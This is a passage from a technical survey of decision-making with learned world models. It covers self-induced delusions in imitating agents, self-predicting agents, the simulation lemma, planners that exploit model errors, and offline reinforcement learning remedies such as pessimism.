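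The error can grow when the agent acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert chose the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that did not know which machine was best then played 20 rounds.

If the imitator treats its own choice as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best, relative to any other, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A round without a payout should divide those odds by 3, so they still double, and the imitator becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses. In two of three runs, it settled mainly on a wrong machine. When it updated only on the payouts, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs. Three runs is a small sample,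 but the calculation explains the difference.

Language models generate text in the same way, one word or word fragment at a time. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked who wrote a research paper, guesses Maxwell. The people who wrote its training text usually named an author because they knew who it was. The model may therefore treat the name in its own answer as evidence and repeat it with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the observations already reveal the hidden fact, as they would if the robot's camera showed the wet ground.

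### Training on real results

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that uses an expert who knows the hidden fact. The model predicts the expert's next action, then takes its own action. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model learns from the difference between that and its prediction, but the sequence continues from the model's action. This way, the model learns how to act after choices it made without knowing the hidden fact.

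Recordings cannot replace the expert, even if they contain every possible sequence. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording.

Douglas and colleagues show that an agent can correct the error without an expert if it acts and then retrains on what happened. Let $\tau(s \mid a, w)$ be the probability of outcome $s$ after action $a$ when the hidden fact is $w$. From the expert's data, a model learns

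$$\sum_w \tau(s \mid a, w)\, P(w \mid a)$$

In data from the model's own actions, the action is independent of $w$ because the model had no access to $w$ when it chose. The factor $P(w \mid a)$ therefore becomes $P(w)$, and the model learns the interventional probability even though it never observes $w$. A robot that takes the ramp in all weather and retrains on those trips will learn the interventional probability of 57.5 per cent.

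This corrects predictions only for actions the model takes when it is in control. If the robot never uses the ramp, its estimate stays at 95 per cent. The new trips also have to outweigh the old ones or replace them. If engineers add 500 of the robot's ramp trips to 500 of the operator's, the combined success rate is 76 per cent, which is wrong for both the robot and the operator.

The results must come from the world as well. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is added to the text it later learns from, retraining will only confirm its delusions. The new text contains the model's guess about Maxwell but no check of who wrote the paper.

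Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, and the correct settings of the other five varied. They trained a small sequence model on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open once the last switches were set. It predicted this even when it had set those switches by guessing. After the model retrained on its own attempts, with the failures marked, the gap between its predicted chance of success and the true one fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of divergence. Its accuracy in finding the solution rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so it had mostly learned how often its guesses would fail.

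### Expecting a less capable successor

The hidden fact can also be the kind of agent that is acting. A model that has learned from many players predicts what usually follows a move, but when it plays to win, it will follow the move differently from most of them. Douglas and colleagues call the resulting error predictor-policy incoherence.

Their example is a game of three rounds, in each of which the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next. Starting with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds. Players who choose at random therefore win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart. To get a capable player from a model of these games, its user asks what a player who goes on to win would do. Among random players who win, the share who started with a diamond is

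$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The model therefore starts with a heart two times in three. If it starts with a diamond, it will go on to play two more diamonds, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Starting with a diamond would therefore win every time for the model, although it acts on a prediction that a diamond wins one time in four. The model has made no mistake about the rules or the recorded games.

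Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this. Diamonds now always win and hearts win half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining like this leads to an optimal policy in any finite, fully visible decision process of fixed length with a win-or-lose result at the end.

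The proof requires the initial policy to give every action a nonzero probability in every state. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of leading to a win and then rescales, so an action that starts at zero stays there. In practice, a very small probability can have the same effect. If the initial model starts with a diamond once in a million games, a batch of 10,000 games has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a game, and without one the batch contains no evidence in favour of starting with a diamond.

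A test on noughts and crosses partly agreed with the theory. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games and set to win scored 0.71 on average when it moved first against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83. The measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6, but the theorem guarantees a decrease only in the limit.

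### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only what follows from them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study Bayesian agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis $\lambda$, which they call a universe, describes both an environment and the agent acting in it. To evaluate an action $a$ after a history $h$, the agent supposes that it has taken $a$ and updates the weights of its hypotheses:

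$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here $\lambda(a \mid h)$ is the probability that universe $\lambda$ gives to the action, and $\rho(a \mid h)$ is the average of these probabilities over all universes, weighted by the agent's current beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately choose this update, although it looks like the one that produces delusions. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and the other player 0. An agent that holds its copy's move fixed gains 1 by defecting, whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its own move as evidence of its copy's move expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. In the box example, the location of the prize influenced the expert's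 choice but not the model's. In this game, the same program produces both moves, so the agent's choice does indicate what its copy will do. Decision theorists still disagree about whether it is rational to act on that evidence.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, takes the opposite approach. His agent's hypotheses also describe both actions and observations, but only the world's responses change their weights. This design rules out delusions, and it also means that the agent learns nothing about its twin's move from its own. His bound on the agent's imitation errors applies to the history that actually occurs.

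### Actions that are almost certain not to happen

Treating an action as evidence causes trouble when an agent knows that it won't take that action. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this as the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either five dollars or ten, and it decides by reasoning about its own program. Suppose it is certain that it will take the five. In ordinary logic, any statement that begins "if I take the ten" is then true, because the condition is false. One such statement is "if I take the ten, I will get nothing." If the agent relies on that statement, it will take the five, just as it expected.

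With probabilities, certainty makes the prediction undefined, since $P(o \mid a) = P(o, a)/P(a)$ becomes 0/0. A probability slightly above zero makes it defined but fragile. Suppose the delivery robot is almost sure that it will take corridor A. It gives a probability of one in a million to a steering fault that would send it into B and wreck it, and one in 100 million to choosing B while in working order, in which case 90 per cent of parcels would arrive. If it supposes that it has entered B, the fault is 100 times as likely as a normal choice, and the predicted success rate is

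$$\frac{0.9 \times 10^{-8}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-8}} \approx 0.009$$

If the two small probabilities were swapped, the prediction would be 89 per cent. The robot's trips through A give it little reason to prefer either version. If the prediction is 0.9 per cent, the robot will stay out of B and become more confident that it never goes there.

An interventional prediction would leave the probability of a fault at one in a million and put the success rate at about 90 per cent. That rate still depends on the prior if the robot has never entered B, but no longer on how surprising it would be for the robot to go there.

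To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which all actions and results are random is enough. This ensures that a prediction exists but does not make it accurate. If every other universe rules out a trip through B, then supposing such a trip leaves only the random universe, where a parcel is as likely to arrive as not, so the robot would predict 50 per cent whether B was clear or blocked. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a similar self-predicting agent that also never gives a finite history zero probability, but leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero.

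### Trusting one's own later choices

Meulemans and colleagues adapt the convergence theorem for AIXI to also cover predictions of the agent's own actions. Like the original, the adapted theorem requires the true hypothesis to have some weight and gives no guarantee about actions the agent doesn't take.

This matters for agents that plan only a few steps ahead. The $k$-step planner chooses the best plan for its next $k$ actions and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. Wyeth motivates this design with the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, which may enter rooms where radiation corrupts its decisions. If the robot plans as though it will control all its later actions, it will keep entering those rooms, intending to behave properly once inside. If it instead predicts how it will behave there, it can learn to stay out.

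The same caution can keep an agent from a good plan. In an example from Wyeth's post, an agent on an island would like to reach another island but would rather stay than drown. It swims well and would swim if it jumped in. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent plans one step ahead and predicts a 60 per cent chance that it would let itself sink, it values jumping at only 0.4. It stays, so it never discovers that it would have swum. Planning two steps ahead would solve the problem if swimming took one action, but for a longer swim, the agent's estimate would again depend on predicting its own behaviour.

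A proof that such agents become optimal therefore needs a premise about actions they do not take. Meulemans and colleagues' result for $k$-step planners holds under additional assumptions about the mixture, including one called "sensibly off-policy". Wyeth criticises a similarly named assumption, "reasonable off-policy", from an earlier paper on a self-predicting version of AIXI. He argues that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", because in the island example it amounts to knowing, without ever having jumped in, that one will swim.

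Wyeth tried to replace it with a clearer condition. He argued that an agent's choices should be nearly optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its current rule in the true environment. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Even a small doubt can cause this. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it follows a rule that never selects B. When it supposes that it has taken B, it must rule out that hypothesis, so the remaining 0.1 per cent determines the whole prediction.

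He describes one condition under which the values do converge. If something outside the agent's control gives every action a fixed minimum chance of occurring at each step, the agent will see the results of every action, including those it would never choose. These accidental actions have the same effect as AIQI's constant random exploration and carry the same risk.

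## How a planner turns prediction errors into bad choices

A planner chains its world model's predictions together to find where a sequence of actions leads, which lets small errors add up. It also compares many sequences to find the one with the best predicted result, which favours actions whose value the model overestimates. These are often actions that the data seldom contains.

### How errors add up along a plan

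Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It has the correct reward function but only an estimate of where each action leads. The highest possible value is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

The total variation distance measures the model's error at a single step. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to the same event. If a turn brings the robot to the next junction with probability 0.998 and otherwise leaves it in place, and the model puts the probability of reaching the junction at 0.999, the distance is 0.001. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance in any situation that the plan reaches.

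Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma (2002) bounds how far these errors can shift the plan's predicted value. To derive a simple form of it, let $V_k$ be the plan's value when the first $k$ transitions come from the real environment and the rest come from the model. $V_0$ is the model's estimate, and $V_k$ approaches the true value as $k$ grows.

Going from $V_k$ to $V_{k+1}$ changes only one transition. Up to that point the robot is in the real environment in both cases, and afterwards it is in the model in both cases. The change moves at most $\varepsilon$ of probability from some next states to others. The value of the next state lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it comes $k+1$ steps into the plan, so

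$$|V_{k+1} - V_k| \le \gamma^{k+1}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding up these differences for all $k$ gives the lemma:

$$|V_{\text{true}} - V_{\text{model}}| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 9.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. An error of a tenth of a percentage point at each step can therefore shift a plan's estimated value by almost a tenth of the scale. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same error per step can shift it by at most 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 10, or just under 1 per cent.

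For larger errors, the simple bound soon exceeds the scale itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ it is 198, which is no limit at all. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with the tightest possible version. If $\varepsilon$ limits the error in every situation, the tight bound is

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

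The tight bound is lower because an imagined trip can diverge from the real one for the first time only once, and the resulting error is at most the value that remains at that point. The bound is 66 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 9.0 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

### Where the error counts

In the derivation, the first $k$ transitions are real and follow the plan. The errors that count are therefore those in the situations where the plan takes the robot, whether or not the log contains them. Jiang gives the exact size of the value error:

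$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,V_{\text{model}}(s')\right]\right|$$

Here $d$ is how often the plan visits each situation and action in the real environment, with later visits discounted. The formula also implies that confusing two next states does not affect the result if the model gives them the same value, and that errors in opposite directions can cancel.

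Suppose the robot took corridor B on 5 per cent of its recorded trips, and its model has an error of 0.2 in B and none in A. The average error over the log is 0.01, but a plan that goes through B has an error of 0.2. The second figure is the first multiplied by the largest ratio of how often the plan visits any situation and action to how often the log does, which here is $1/0.05 = 20$. If the log has no trips through B, the ratio is infinite and a low error on the log does not limit the plan's error.

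### When small errors grow

Jiang points out that the lemma is hard to reconcile with model-based agents' reputation for compounding errors, where a slightly wrong prediction becomes the input to the next one and the predicted trajectory drifts away from the real one. As a share of the highest possible value, the error grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. No method that learns from single transitions can do better in general, and popular model-free methods often do worse when used to find a policy, with an error that grows as the square of this number.

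His explanation is that most practical models do not limit the kind of one-step error that the lemma depends on. The lemma requires accurate probabilities, but many learned models predict a single next state and are trained to reduce the distance between that state and the recorded one. If the predicted position of the robot is off by 1 mm, that distance is tiny. The total variation distance is still 1, the largest possible, because the model gives no probability to the state that actually follows, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

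A small distance is still good enough if nearby states have similar values. In Jiang's condition, the value that the model gives to a state changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance:

$$|V_{\text{model}}(s) - V_{\text{model}}(\tilde{s})| \le L\,\|s - \tilde{s}\|$$

If the value function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, a one-step prediction that misses by a distance $x$ misjudges the value of the next state by at most $Lx$. On a flat floor, $L$ is small, so a millimetre of error hardly matters. $L$ is very large at the edge of a stairwell, where a millimetre can make the difference between a delivery and a fall.

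$L$ can also be large because small differences grow. If the distance between two positions doubles at each step, a 1 mm gap becomes about a metre after ten steps. If differences stay the same size, ten errors of 1 mm add up to at most 1 cm. Linear control problems, such as keeping a simple machine near a set point, are a standard case where values vary smoothly and the usual training loss is justified.

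Planning can also go wrong when the model predicts an impossible state. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie, which found that models trained on raw pixels easily produce images that the real system never could, and that errors then often accumulate badly. An example would be an image of the robot halfway through a wall. No log contains a transition that starts there, so no data supports the model's next prediction, even if every action in the plan is familiar.

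### Picking the winner

Accumulated prediction errors affect the evaluation of any single plan. Choosing among plans introduces a separate error, even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose 100 actions are all equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so if the standard deviation is 0.1, the chosen action's estimate will be about 0.25 too high on average. This overestimate grows slowly as the planner considers more actions, from an average of 1.5 standard deviations for 10 actions to 3.9 for 10,000.

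A planner loses nothing by choosing among equally good actions; the harm comes when the model predicts some actions less accurately than others. In the earlier robot example, the standard error was 0.16 for a corridor taken on 1 per cent of 1,000 trips and 0.016 for the usual corridor. Suppose 10 of the 100 actions have the larger standard error and the other 90 have the smaller one. The planner then chooses one of the 10 poorly covered actions more than 99 per cent of the time and overrates it by about 0.25. Even if only one action were poorly covered, the planner would choose it about 40 per cent of the time.

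If the 10 poorly covered actions are actually worth 0.1 less than the rest, the planner still picks one of them about 88 per cent of the time, and each time it does, its regret is 0.1. These actions are as likely to be underrated as overrated, but the planner passes over the underrated ones, so the underestimates do not offset the overestimates.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but similar actions tend to share their errors. An error common to all candidates leaves the ranking unchanged, so the figure of 3.9 overstates the risk of searching 10,000 nearly identical plans. An agent that keeps learning can correct an overestimate by acting on it, but one with a fixed model will repeat the mistake whenever the situation recurs. Model-free agents also favour overestimated actions.

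### How easily a wrong model reverses a ranking

Researchers call this failure model exploitation, a phrase that became common after 2018. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) define a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. They prove that almost every wrong model is exploitable. The only exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies correctly or rank all policies equally. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it requires a set of policies that includes all small variations on at least one of them.

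A model can rank every single action correctly and still be exploitable. Suppose corridors A, B and C deliver 80, 90 and 50 per cent of parcels. The robot's model has 85 per cent for B and is otherwise right, so it puts the three corridors in the correct order. Compare two policies that nearly always use B:

| Policy | True success rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B on 99% of trips, C on 1% | 89.60% | 84.65% |
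| B on 95% of trips, A on 5% | 89.50% | 84.75% |

The model prefers the wrong policy, but the difference is a tenth of a percentage point. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small reversals like this one are unlikely to matter for safety. They therefore also ask when a model can avoid large ones, where the model and the environment each prefer a different policy by more than some tolerance $c$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a one-step error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, no such reversal exists if

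$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+c) + \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + 4c/\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

This "safe horizon" follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. If the tolerance is 1, the most the agent can earn in a single step, the right-hand side simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A one-step error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning ten times as far ahead with the same guarantee therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The error has to be this small for every action in every situation, and a log with poor coverage is not enough to verify this.

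### A model with and without the untaken actions

Researchers can reset a simulator to a recorded situation and run a different action, which can reveal a model's errors about actions that weren't taken. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) uses this method to measure what happens when a planner relies on a model trained only on an expert's choices.

In the Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target of the same shape. Pandya used 206 human demonstrations, containing about 25,000 transitions, to train a small network to imitate the demonstrator and predict the results of actions. One version learned to predict from the demonstrations alone. The other also learned from 48,104 simulated transitions, generated by running a perturbed copy of the demonstrator's next eight actions from every fourth recorded state. Both versions had the same number of training updates and imitated the same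 expert actions. Pandya repeated the training 15 times.

To plan, the agent starts from the sequence of 12 actions that its imitation policy would take, adds random disturbances to make 256 candidates, and predicts the outcome of each. It then takes the first action of the best candidate and plans again. These were the average results:

| Measure | Demonstrations only | With simulated alternatives |
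|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Prediction error, random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Regret of the chosen sequence | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Share of target covered, imitation policy only | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Share of target covered, with planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |

The errors in the top two rows are squared errors relative to the normal spread of each quantity. They can be compared within a row but not between the two rows, because the test with recorded actions covers the whole state over 15 steps, while the test with random actions covers only the block over 10 steps. On recorded actions in unseen demonstrations, the two models were indistinguishable. On random actions, the model trained only on demonstrations had a larger error than the 0.023 of a reference that assumed the agent did nothing.

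The rank correlation and the regret come from a separate test. Both models scored the same 256 candidates in each of 1,911 situations, and the simulator supplied the true costs. The regret is approximately in pixels. The model chose better sequences with the simulated alternatives in all 15 training runs.

Planning with the weaker model was far worse than not planning. The imitation policy covered 72.1 per cent of the target by itself, but coverage fell to 43.8 per cent when the planner used the same network to try to improve on the policy's proposals. The planner could always have kept the policy's own proposal, which was among the candidates, but it replaced good proposals with worse ones whose predicted results were better.

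Even the better model still overestimated the plans it selected. On average, it predicted 10.9 pixels of progress from the chosen plan, but in the simulator the plan achieved 1.2. The selection effect would produce such a gap, though Pandya leaves open which errors about contact or movement cause each failure.

The agent was already proposing sequences good enough to do better, but the learned model's scores did not pick them out. When Pandya kept the learned proposals but had the simulator score them, the share of the target covered rose by 12.2 percentage points, again in every run. When he kept the learned scores but had the simulator produce the proposals, he detected no improvement.

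Some details limit what the experiment shows. On fresh episodes from a scripted expert, the model with simulated alternatives was also better at predicting recorded actions, with an error of 0.020 against 0.042, so the two kinds of accuracy sometimes improve together. The better planner only matched a network trained purely to imitate, which covered 78.3 per cent of the target. The planner finished the task more often than that network, in 32.8 per cent of attempts against 23.3, but Pandya detected no such advantage over a more carefully tuned imitator.

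A smaller study of a robot arm opening a door had similar results. Adding data from a noisy expert raised the planner's success rate from 78.6 to 88.2 per cent, but simple imitation succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time.

### Low error without attention to the action

A model that ignores the action can fit expert demonstrations, as described earlier. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, give another reason why such a model can have a low error, which applies when it predicts a compact numerical summary of the camera image. Most of the image stays the same from one moment to the next. Let $z_t$ be the summary at step $t$ and $\delta_t$ the change that follows, so that $z_{t+1} = z_t + \delta_t$. A model that always predicts no change has an expected error of

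$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{t+1} - z_t\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_t\|^2,$$

which is small whenever the changes are small. But the model predicts the same final state for every sequence of actions. A planner that scores sequences by how close they end to a goal then gives all of them the same score, and has no basis for choosing to reach for an object over moving away from it.

Qiu and colleagues changed the training in two ways. Their model predicts the change $\delta_t$ instead of the whole next summary. During training, they also use additional networks to infer the action from the current summary and the predicted next one, which is possible only if the prediction reflects the action. They discard these networks afterwards and leave the planner unchanged.

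In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. The planner used the cross-entropy method. It sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new sequences around those, and repeated this 30 times. From starting positions like those in the data, success rose from 73.3 per cent for the baseline model, LeWorldModel, to 90.7 per cent. From hard starts, where the gripper was not touching the cube and the cube had sometimes been displaced, it rose from 3.7 to 52.0 per cent. Predicting the change was enough by itself to bring success from hard starts to 34.7 per cent, and one of the two action-recovery objectives added most of the rest. The other objective had a small benefit that depended on how heavily it was weighted.

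A developer who picked the model with the lowest prediction error would have picked the worst one for planning among the five versions that Qiu and colleagues compared. The baseline had the lowest error and the lowest success from hard starts, and the full AD-WM model had the highest error. These figures do not prove that AD-WM predicts the world less accurately, because each version's error is measured in its own summaries, whose scale can differ.

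The quality of the sequences that the planner keeps was a better guide to success from hard starts. Running all 300 candidates in a simulator gives the regret, which is how much worse the best of the 30 kept sequences is than the best of all 300. Across 15 trained models, low regret had a rank correlation of 0.86 with success. The correlation between predicted and true rankings of all 300 candidates had a weakly negative association with success, at −0.40. A planner that keeps only the top tenth gains nothing from ranking the other sequences correctly. In Pandya's experiment, the ranking of all candidates and the regret improved together, so it cannot show which mattered.

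A version of AD-WM picked up and placed objects in 32 of 45 trials on a real Franka robot arm. V-JEPA 2-AC, which used the same image encoder, data and planner, succeeded in 19. People supplied intermediate goal images by hand, and the researchers tested the two models in separate blocks without randomising the order, so a change in conditions could account for part of the difference. In simulation, AD-WM had a higher average than its baseline in four of five environments, though one of those differences could be due to chance. In the fifth, Push-T, its average was slightly lower, at 92 per cent against 94.

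Choosing actions without search sometimes worked better. A competing system, INTACT, has a mode that does this. That mode did better than AD-WM from familiar starts and from the easier of the hard starts, where it succeeded up to 99.3 per cent of the time. From the hardest starts, it succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25.3 per cent for AD-WM.

Prediction error can also be misleading because it weights every feature of the world equally. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, compared 55 models in a grid world where they knew which features affected the right decision. Planning success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error on the relevant features. Two models whose total error differed by 1 per cent had success rates of 97 and 37 per cent. The relevant features depend on the task, so a different task could reverse the ranking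 of models. For the delivery robot, an error about the colour of the walls in corridor B is harmless unless the robot is asked to find the red door.

### Search that leads away from the data

The planners described so far sample candidates at random and keep the good ones. If the model is a neural network, a planner can instead calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted result, and adjust all the actions in the direction that improves it. With $\hat{z}_{H+1}$ as the predicted state after $H$ actions and $z_{\text{goal}}$ as the goal, each adjustment is

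$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \,\|\hat{z}_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets its size. This gradient-based planning is much faster than sampling, because it needs far fewer imagined trips.

Gradient descent finds the model's errors more efficiently than random sampling, which comes across overestimated actions by chance. Gradient descent follows any slope in the predictions, including slopes that exist only in the model. The same method can find small changes to a photograph that make an image classifier mislabel it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* argues that the search drives the model into states that are rare or absent in its training data, where errors are large and build up over the rest of the plan. On Push-T, the study compared the model's predictions with a simulator and found larger errors on the planner's action sequences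 than on the expert's.

One remedy in the study, online world modelling, exposes the planner's mistakes by running its action sequences in the simulator. The true outcomes go into the training data, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in 2011, in which a learner acts for itself and receives corrections in the states it reaches.

On Push-T, this training removed the extra error on planned actions, but the planner's success rate stayed at 76 per cent. The rate also stayed at 80 per cent on Wall, a task where the agent has to find a door between two rooms, but rose from 68 to 88 per cent in a maze. Each rate comes from 50 attempts. The training corrects errors on the action sequences that the planner chose using the old model. With the new model, the planner searches differently and may reach other states where that model is wrong,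 which could partly explain the lack of improvement.

Adversarial training, which uses no new outcomes, worked better in the study. For each recorded transition, it looks for the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome despite that change. The success rate rose to 92 per cent on Push-T and to at least 94 per cent on the other two tasks. Planning by the cross-entropy method with the original model reached 92 per cent on Push-T and 82 per cent on Wall, but took about ten times as long.

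This training makes the predicted result vary more smoothly with the actions, so the search encounters fewer false slopes. It assumes that slightly different actions have the same outcome, which is an instance of the smoothness assumption discussed earlier. This is reasonable for pushing a block across a table but would be wrong at the edge of a stairwell, and the method would not reveal the error because it never checks the outcome of a changed action.

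### Failures that better predictions would not fix

A planner can also fail when its predictions are correct. In Pandya's experiment, one version of the planner started each search from its previous plan instead of from the imitation policy. It covered only 49.4 per cent of the target, even with the simulator replacing the learned model so that every prediction was correct.

A planner that looks too few steps ahead may have no useful signal to follow. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) finds that planning fails even with a perfect predictor when the target lies beyond the last step the planner imagines. If the robot imagines only ten steps and the lift is fifty steps away behind a wall, the sequence that ends closest to the lift may be one in which the robot drives up to the wall and stops.

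*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines such a case in LeWorldModel, the baseline that Qiu and colleagues used. In a two-room environment, the planner reached 94 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of those 100 steps away. The paper attributes the difference to the objective the planner uses to score imagined outcomes, and concludes that the model itself needed no improvement. Among three saved versions of the model, those that predicted a single step more accurately also planned better for near goals, but the least accurate version was the best at reaching distant ones.

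## Planning within the limits of the data

An agent that learns from a fixed log cannot check a doubtful prediction by acting on it. It can plan cautiously by preferring actions that the log covers well, and can sometimes draw more information from the records it has.

### Overestimates that no experience corrects

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) showed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning with neural networks can perform badly on another policy's data, though in principle it can learn from any policy's data. They trained pairs of agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both agents used the same algorithm, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, and learned from the same stored transitions, but only one chose the actions that produced them. The other did much worse in every trial. When it learned from a trained expert's data instead,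 it soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error. The Q-learning update can rely on an estimate for an action that the log lacks, as in the earlier example of the lift and the ramp. They show that an agent that keeps its estimates in a table learns the optimal values of a fictitious environment whose transition probabilities match the frequencies in the log. In that environment, every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial estimate in the table.

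Suppose the programmer started every estimate at 1, and the delivery robot's log contains the lift at the end of corridor A but not the ramp. The ramp then keeps its value of 1 forever. If the lift delivers 80 per cent of parcels and the discount factor is 0.9, the robot values corridor A at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ instead of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

In a neural network, the error can also compound with each update. Suppose a recorded action earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, so that with a discount factor of 0.99 its true value is 100. If the network always rates some untaken action 5 per cent higher than the recorded one, each update replaces the estimate $Q$ with $1 + 0.99 \times 1.05\,Q$, or about $1 + 1.04\,Q$, so the estimate grows without limit.

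Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can help an agent that acts in its environment by prompting it to explore, but an agent that learns only from a fixed log never corrects them. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a model to generate actions like those in the log, then chooses the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions, a simple version of the method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log.

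A later analysis, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), examines where the overrated actions lie. Many networks consist of units whose output is zero below some threshold and a straight line above it. The output of such a network soon follows a straight line outside the training data, so a value that rises towards the edge of the data keeps rising beyond it. If the robot's log contains speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second, and faster trips earned slightly more, the network may give the robot's top speed the highest value, even if the robot would tip over on a bend at that speed.

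The study trained value estimates only on the recorded actions in four standard datasets, then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each situation. The recorded actions averaged 62 to 84 per cent of the largest possible size, while the highest-rated actions averaged 95 to 99 per cent, almost the limit of what the simulated robots could do. Layer normalisation, a common technique that keeps a network's outputs within bounds, hardly changed this.

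PARS, the study's own method, makes the value estimates decrease outside the data. It trains the network to give the lowest possible value to actions that no robot could perform, such as moving at hundreds of times its top speed. It also combines layer normalisation with larger rewards, which makes the network treat unrecorded actions as less similar to recorded ones. Because a network cannot learn the true trend beyond its data, the study justifies the decrease by what the agent needs.

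### Scoring actions by a low estimate

Pessimism is a more general form of the same idea. Let $\hat{u}(a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$, and let $\Gamma(a)$ be a penalty that grows as the data about $a$ becomes thinner. The agent chooses

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a\,\left[\hat{u}(a) - \Gamma(a)\right].$$

Suppose the penalties are large enough that every estimate lies within $\Gamma(a)$ of the true value $u(a)$. Then for any other action $b$,

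$$u(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{a}) - \Gamma(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(b) - \Gamma(b) \;\ge\; u(b) - 2\,\Gamma(b).$$

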